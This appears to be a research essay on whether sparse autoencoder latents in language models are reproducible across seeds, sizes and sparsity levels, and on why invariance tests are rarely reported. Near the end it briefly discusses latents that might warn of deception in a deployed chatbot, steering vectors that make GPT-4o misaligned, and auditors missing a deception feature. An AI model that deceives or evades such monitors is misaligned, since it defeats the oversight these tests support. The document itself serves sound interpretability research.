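The theorem requires the inputs to be "rich", which roughly means that every combination of K features occurs, with freely varying strengths. This condition rules out Leask and colleagues' blue-square latents. If blue and square always have a strength of 1, one combined latent reconstructs a blue square perfectly. But if their strengths can differ, the combined latent can get no closer to an input of (1, 2) than (1.5, 1.5), a squared error of 0.5, while two separate latents can still reconstruct it exactly.

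Real inputs can't satisfy the condition for every plausible set of features. For example, if "starts with S" and "starts with T" are both atomic features of single words, some combinations of features never occur, because no word starts with both letters.

The theorem is about exact dictionaries, while real ones are too small and only approximate the activations. The team's "recovery principle" covers these. With the features in order of frequency, a dictionary of m latents recovers feature i if

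p_i ≥ C × T(m), where T(m) = p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + … + p_M

Here p_i is the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and T(m) is the sum of the frequencies of all features except the m most common. The constant C doesn't depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and rarer features meet the condition.

The guarantee is weak. If the i-th feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, so with C = 1 the theorem guarantees the √m most common features. That is 64 features for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 362 for one of 131,072, and a larger C would mean fewer. If frequencies fall only as 1/i, the combined frequency of the rare features can be so large that the theorem guarantees nothing. The team's simulations recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

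The recovery principle also assumes that every input has exactly K active features, that the dictionary is trained with the same K, and that no feature always accompanies another. Parent and child features, such as music and jazz, break the last assumption. The team proved a separate theorem for families of one parent and two children. It guarantees that latents fire on the right inputs, but not that their directions are correct.

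### Which latents persist as the dictionary grows?

If the theory is right, many latents in a small dictionary should have a match in every larger one. The team tested this on the same two embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron, repeatedly doubling the dictionary size from 512 to 131,072 latents. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6% of directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. Matching latents by their values instead of their directions gave 59.7% and 66.4%.

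For Gemini, the team also trained dictionaries with a different seed or a different k. The two smallest dictionaries in the table originally had k = 32, and the largest had k = 64.

| Latents | Match in a dictionary with another seed | Match in a dictionary with k = 128 | Match in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 76.0% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 50.3% | 48.5% |

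In dictionaries of 32,768 latents, persistence is nearly as high as agreement between seeds. But in dictionaries of 512, at least 32% of the latents reappeared with another seed yet failed to persist in at least one larger dictionary. These latents are reliable, but they depend on the dictionary being small, so agreement between seeds can't show that a latent is atomic.

We can't easily judge whether 70% is a success for the theory, because "many" doesn't specify a proportion. The simulations provide a better standard. They used the correct k and artificial data that had no parent and child features but otherwise fitted the theory. In these simulations, 94% to 96% of latents persisted when matched by value at a threshold of 0.8. The real 4,096-latent dictionaries reached only 60% to 66%, even at the looser threshold of 0.7. Poor training, the wrong k or features that aren't atomic could all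 explain the shortfall. A threshold of 0.7 may also count some splitting as persistence, since "blue" and "blue square" would match.

The theory also predicts that general latents lost to splitting will return in larger dictionaries. To test this, the team picked the latent in each Gemini dictionary that best detected words starting with "a". The table shows the share of held-out words on which each latent fired.

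| Latents | k | Words starting with "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents had taken over "ab", "ap" and "as", each with a direction that mixed those two letters with the general "a". The team explains this using an example with three features: pet, cat and dog. With one latent, the autoencoder learns a mixture of all three. With two, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn each feature separately.

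But k also rose from 32 to 128. When the team gave the smaller dictionaries the same k as the largest, the general latent no longer disappeared, which suggests that excessive sparsity was the main cause. This fits with Chanin and colleagues, who found more absorption in sparser dictionaries but concluded that changing size and sparsity was not enough to solve the problem.

Choosing k is still difficult because the k that prevents splitting isn't the one that gives the most persistence. Raising k to 128 in the 4,096-latent dictionaries lowered the share of persistent directions from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron, even though the two largest dictionaries also used 128. If K is a property of the model, one might expect a single k to suit every dictionary size. One possible reason it doesn't is that a small dictionary lacks latents for many of the K features active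 on an input, and so benefits less from a large k.

All of these results come from embedding models, so they may not carry over to single-token activations. The team's results on different training data may not carry over either. The team suggests testing the residual stream next.

### An experiment to separate the three views

Decomposing latents can't settle whether there is a single set of features, because it works in both directions. Leask and colleagues treated a small dictionary as the basic one and broke latents from a large dictionary into parts resembling those of the small one. The atomic theory's team instead treated their largest dictionary as basic. One latent in their 4,096-latent dictionary fired on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and they rebuilt its direction from 17 latents in the largest dictionary, with a cosine similarity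 of 0.975.

Finding a ring doesn't settle whether the underlying features are atomic or continuous either. The atomic theory paper plotted 366 calendar dates using only the values of twelve month-related latents and found curved structure. It concludes that atomic features can produce such shapes by firing together in the right pattern. But a dictionary that had cut a continuous ring into twelve arcs would give a similar plot.

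The three views do make different predictions for an invariance test:

| Change | No privileged set | Curved concepts | Atomic features |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seed | Latents may agree, but only for that size and sparsity | The same subspace, with latents at different positions | The same latents for common features |
| Larger dictionary | New latents and new combinations of old ones | Shorter arcs, so the old latents shift | The old latents stay and rarer ones join them |
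| More active latents | A different set, equally valid | More latents overlapping at each point | General latents return once k is right |

Under all three views, common features can be stable if they are simple directions, so high match rates for frequent latents are weak evidence for any one view over the others. The persistence results are consistent with all three, since more frequent latents were more likely to persist (an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in dictionaries of 16,384 latents or more).

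A concept that is both common and curved would be more informative. If latents divide it into arcs, many latents should represent it, and their positions should vary between seeds. Lim and colleagues found that crowded latents were more stable, which suggests that such division isn't the main source of instability in Pythia 70M, though it could still affect particular concepts.

Colour would be a good test case, because researchers can vary hue in small steps. They could train dictionaries with several seeds, sizes and values of k on text in which all hues are equally common, and record the hue at which each latent fires most strongly. If features are atomic, the peaks should fall at the same hues for every seed, and larger dictionaries should keep those peaks and add others. If latents are only dividing up a ring, the peaks should shift between seeds and move closer together as the dictionary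 grows. Peaks that agree between seeds but move with every change of size or k would support the view that no dictionary is privileged.

The researchers should then repeat the experiment with some hues made more common in the dictionary's training text. If the peaks shift toward those hues while the language model stays the same, they come from the dictionary.

This wouldn't test combinations such as Einstein. To test those, researchers could raise k at a fixed dictionary size, again with several seeds. An Einstein latent would be a better candidate for an atomic feature if it remained alongside separate latents for science and Germany than if it disappeared.

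### What to compare if only the subspace is identifiable

If the peaks shift, researchers can still test invariance, but they should compare groups of latents. They first have to decide which latents belong together. Decoder cosine is a poor guide, because the latents at 0° and 90° in dictionary A have a cosine of zero even though they cover the same ring. In a small test with three latents for each of three concepts, Bhalla and colleagues recovered the groups from statistics on which latents fire together, but not from decoder cosine.

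Next, researchers can compare the subspaces that the groups span. If P_A and P_B project onto two subspaces with r dimensions each, their overlap is

trace(P_A P_B) / r

This overlap is 1 for the two ring dictionaries, because both groups span the same plane. Two random r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an average overlap of r/d. For a plane in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, that is 0.003, so a high overlap is unlikely to arise by chance. For a group spanning 450 dimensions, roughly as many as Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents filled, the average is 0.59, so a high overlap is much less informative.

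Two groups of latents can span the same plane and still place Tuesday at different points in it, so researchers should add up each group's contributions to the reconstruction and compare the totals on new texts. In dictionaries A and B, the total for Tuesday is (0.62, 0.78), although no latent in A has the same value as a latent in B. A constant shift between the totals would violate scalar invariance, as it would for a single latent.

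Bhalla and colleagues also compared different types of autoencoder. The decoder directions agreed weakly, and the latents' values on random text agreed only slightly better. The values agreed strongly on texts about one concept whose activations form a ring. Some of that agreement is unavoidable, because any dictionary that reconstructs the activations well has to preserve the ring. One could measure how much by repeating the comparison with dictionaries that have random decoder directions but reconstruct the activations equally well.

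In the last step, the researchers move the whole group's total from Tuesday's position to Wednesday's under each condition and check whether the model's answers change in the same way. If they do, the researchers can report that the model represents days of the week on a ring in a particular plane, but not that it has a feature for Sunday to Tuesday, because that latent exists only in dictionary A.

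## Why are invariance tests rarely reported?

Mechanistic Validity's case study of autoencoder features rates invariance "Not tested" and finds no comparisons across conditions. If the case study dates from around the last update to the framework's measurement page, on 16 May 2026, that verdict was already too strong, because Kissane and colleagues had compared training texts in 2024, and Balcells and colleagues had compared layers. The case study also finds no systematic comparison between language models, although Lan and colleagues published one in 2024.

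Invariance tests are reported less often for individual findings than for autoencoders as a method. Most comparisons so far evaluate the method and average match rates over thousands of latents. These averages don't show whether GPT-4o's toxic persona latent would reappear in a second dictionary, and Wang and colleagues describe only one dictionary. Kissane and colleagues did follow a single named feature, refusal, but didn't repeat the comparison across seeds.

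Mechanistic Validity describes the typical case and doesn't count papers, so it gives no rate of reporting. The nearest thing to a count is an audit of a related omission, Lin and Liu's *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026). It covered ten papers, three of them about autoencoders or close relatives, and looked for assumptions such as that a dictionary recovers the model's own features and not an arbitrary alternative. None of the ten had a section on such assumptions, and none had what Lin and Liu counted as a falsifiability test. The audit shows that well-known papers left the assumption unstated, but it doesn't measure how common this is today, because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, one person coded them, and the three on autoencoders date from 2023 and 2024.

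### What a second dictionary costs

Training more dictionaries takes computing time, but not much on small models. Song and colleagues trained three dictionaries per setting on 500 million tokens each. Chanin, working alone, trained 12 on 300 million tokens each and four on 1.5 billion each, for a total of 9.6 billion.

Training ten dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, five on each of two kinds of text, would take roughly 50 hours on one processor. A dictionary of 65,536 latents has 2 × 2,304 × 65,536 ≈ 302 million weights. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so 500 million tokens require about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations. A processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would need two and a half hours for this. Running half of Gemma to produce the activations would take about as long again, which brings the total to about five hours per dictionary.

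The compute required better explains why invariance tests are rarely reported for the largest models. Wang and colleagues' dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the one in this example, and GPT-4o's activation vectors probably have more dimensions than Gemma's. Outsiders couldn't repeat the work even with enough compute, because they have no access to those activations.

Testing one named latent also takes less compute than comparing whole dictionaries. Once researchers have a second dictionary, they can find the latent's nearest neighbour by computing one cosine similarity per candidate. Those who can't train a second dictionary could use a classifier like the one Lim and colleagues built to predict stability from a single run.

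Many researchers download a dictionary instead of training one. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 autoencoders for public use, covering seven types, three sizes and a range of sparsity levels on two language models. They used the same data in the same order for every autoencoder and describe no repeat runs with another seed. Researchers who download these dictionaries can therefore check whether a latent persists across sizes and sparsity levels, but not across seeds or training texts.

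The compute required can't fully explain that gap, because repeating one setting with a new seed would have added less than 0.5% to the tokens used for the suite. The team trained a wider variety of autoencoders instead, which is reasonable for comparing types. But even for that, one seed may not be enough. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder with three seeds each and scored them on the same benchmark. On several metrics, a different variant scored best under each seed.

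### What the standard benchmark leaves out

SAEBench is also the usual way to show that a new kind of autoencoder is an improvement. It has eight metrics:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text from the reconstructed activations |
| Automated interpretability | How well a label predicts which texts activate the latent |
| Sparse probing | How well one or a few latents detect a known concept, such as sentiment |
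| Absorption | How often other latents take over from the main latent for a word's first letter |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can move Paris to Japan without changing the language spoken there |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biological knowledge and spares the rest |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether ablating a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
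| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether ablating the latents for one class leaves classifiers for other classes unharmed |

Each metric scores one dictionary at a time. Two dictionaries could get the same eight scores with no latents in common, so making latents more reproducible would not directly improve the results.

Some of the metrics come close to testing invariance. The absorption metric detects latents that stop firing on some of the words they should cover, which is a failure of invariance across inputs. Sparse probing uses several datasets but selects the best latents separately for each task, so it can't show whether a latent chosen on one dataset works on another. Heindrich and colleagues tested this for answerability.

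High scores don't guarantee that a second dictionary would contain the same features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, autoencoders with some weights frozen at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. If the frozen weights are the decoder directions, the directions in two such autoencoders with different seeds would match no better than chance.

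Karvonen and colleagues wanted their benchmark to take no more than one or two hours per autoencoder. Comparing dictionaries trained from two different seeds would exceed that limit if it included training the second dictionary. But developers could train the second one in advance, and the benchmark is designed to accept new metrics. Song and colleagues propose reporting consistency between runs as a standard measure, alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

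### No agreed measure, and no clear meaning for a failure

A researcher who does train a second dictionary has to choose how to compare it with the first. On Pythia 160M, Song and colleagues reported an average cosine of 0.80, while Paulo and Belrose reported that 42% of latents passed their strict rule. Mechanistic Validity refers to a third measure, Jaccard overlap. The two Pythia figures come from different layers and training settings, so the choice of measure explains only part of the gap. But 0.80 sounds much better than 42%, and researchers can compute both measures and publish only the higher one, since no convention requires otherwise.

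Low agreement between seeds is also hard to interpret. In Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, oversized dictionaries disagreed with each other even though they had recovered nearly all the true features. Dictionaries with only 80 latents for 800 features also disagreed, and their latents matched true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.75 and each other with 0.60. Nobody knows the number of true features in a real language model, so a researcher can't easily tell whether dictionaries that disagree have recovered most of the features or are far too small.

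A match in a second dictionary makes a finding somewhat more credible, while a failure raises doubts that may take months to resolve, so the test is unattractive to anyone who already has a good result. Reviewers rarely seem to insist on it, though the evidence for this is indirect. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and sets out what would count as weak, moderate and stronger evidence for four kinds of claim. Its strongest level includes difficult counterexamples, controls for reconstruction error and tests of alternative pathways, but doesn't explicitly require a second dictionary. The survey discusses consistency between runs and lists matching across seeds, paraphrases and languages as future research. So even a critical survey published in October 2026 treats replication across dictionaries more as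 a research topic than as a routine check.

### Psychologists have the tools and seldom use them

Invariance tests are also uncommon in psychology, even though psychologists have had the basic test and rules of thumb for decades and can run the test on answers they have already collected. This suggests that limited resources and the lack of a standard method are not the main obstacles.

Maassen and colleagues searched 426 psychology articles with open data. In 96 of these articles, they found 929 comparisons of groups, conditions or time points. The original researchers had tested invariance for only 4% of these comparisons, and Maassen and colleagues couldn't reproduce any of those tests. They then ran 174 new tests where the data allowed it. Only 26% reached scalar invariance, the level needed to compare averages, and 58% failed completely.

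Hussey and Hughes (2020), in *Hidden Invalidity Among 15 Commonly Used Measures in Social and Personality Psychology*, examined what selective testing can miss, using data from 144,496 experimental sessions covering 15 questionnaires with 26 scales. Most papers check only internal consistency, which is how well the items on a scale agree with one another, and 88% of the scales looked valid by that standard. Hussey and Hughes then added immediate and delayed repeat testing, a check of the factor structure, and tests of invariance across age and gender. Only one of the 26 scales (4%) did well on every test.

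The 4% is the share of scales that passed every test, not just the invariance test. A scale with a 60% chance of passing each of six independent tests would pass all six about 5% of the time. On the website Replication Index, Schimmack (2019) objected that Hussey and Hughes had ignored evidence that the scales correlate with what they should and not with what they shouldn't. In another post, Schimmack argued that Hussey and Hughes had fitted a model already known to be false, so its poor fit was no surprise. If so, some scales may have failed because the assumed factor structure was wrong for everyone, not because the questions worked differently for men and women.

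But these objections don't explain why Hussey and Hughes also found that scales were more likely to fail the tests that papers reported less often. Researchers may be leaving out the tests their scales fail, which Hussey and Hughes call validity hacking, by analogy with trying analyses until one gives a significant result. The rarer tests could also be harder to pass. We can't tell which explanation is right from published papers alone, because they don't show which tests researchers ran but didn't report.

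Sterner, Pargent and colleagues suggest that the rate is also low because the usual test doesn't show why invariance failed. They object to treating it as a "gateway test" that merely permits further analysis, and expect more researchers to use it if it helps them learn about the trait. The same could apply to autoencoders, since finding that a latent's baseline is lower in Cyrillic is a result in itself, whereas finding only "no match" ends the project.

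The comparison with psychology suggests that invariance tests wouldn't become routine even if training took less compute and researchers agreed on a threshold. Psychologists already have both advantages, or close equivalents, and still test only a small minority of comparisons. A requirement from journals and conferences would probably help more. Mechanistic Validity describes measurement failures as the easiest kind to correct, which is true of the technical work on small models but may be optimistic about changing researchers' habits.

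### Which claims need the test

Some researchers skip invariance tests because their claim doesn't depend on the result. Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. In one of their examples, a researcher studying what makes people click on headlines finds a latent for surprise in a dictionary. The researcher can then have people or a language model mark new headlines for surprise and check whether it predicts clicks. If it does, the finding holds even if no other dictionary has a latent for surprise. Differences between seeds may even help, since a second dictionary could provide hypotheses that the first one missed.

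Steering is similar, since a vector that reliably makes a model more polite is useful whether or not it would appear in another dictionary. However, someone who needs only one working vector may not need an autoencoder. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for controlling which language a model writes in, where a direction computed from average differences in the activations scored 84.5 and the equivalent method using an autoencoder's latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

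The table shows what different claims require.

| Claim | What the researcher has to show | Invariance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise in a headline predicts clicks | The prediction holds for new headlines | None across dictionaries |
| Adding this vector makes GPT-4o misaligned | The effect appears on new prompts and is larger than for random vectors | None across dictionaries |
| This latent can warn of deception in a deployed chatbot | One threshold works on new kinds of text and after each update of the model | Scalar, with a fixed dictionary |
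| The model uses a concept more often in English than in Serbian | The latent has the same baseline and threshold in both languages | Scalar, with a fixed dictionary |
| The model has a feature for deception | Dictionaries with other seeds, texts and sizes contain a counterpart with the same effect | At least metric, across dictionaries |
| The model has no feature for deception | Several varied dictionaries and linear probes all fail to find one | The absence has to hold across dictionaries |

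A paper can easily move from one claim in the table to another. Wang and colleagues' steering experiments support the second claim, which doesn't require another dictionary. But in their abstract, they write that a toxic persona feature controls emergent misalignment, which is closer to the fifth claim.

Song and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept that exploring the latents of a single run is worthwhile, but want claims about causes, safety or a model's definitive set of features to be supported by measured stability. Causal claims need to be divided further, because an experiment can show what one vector does without showing that the vector is a unit of the model.

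The last row matters most for safety. An auditor who finds a latent for deception can test it directly by steering with it and running it on new texts. An empty search leaves nothing to test and can be misleading, as the Pile dictionary that lacked a refusal latent shows. Skipping the comparison is therefore hardest to defend when an auditor reports, from one downloaded dictionary, that a model has no such feature.
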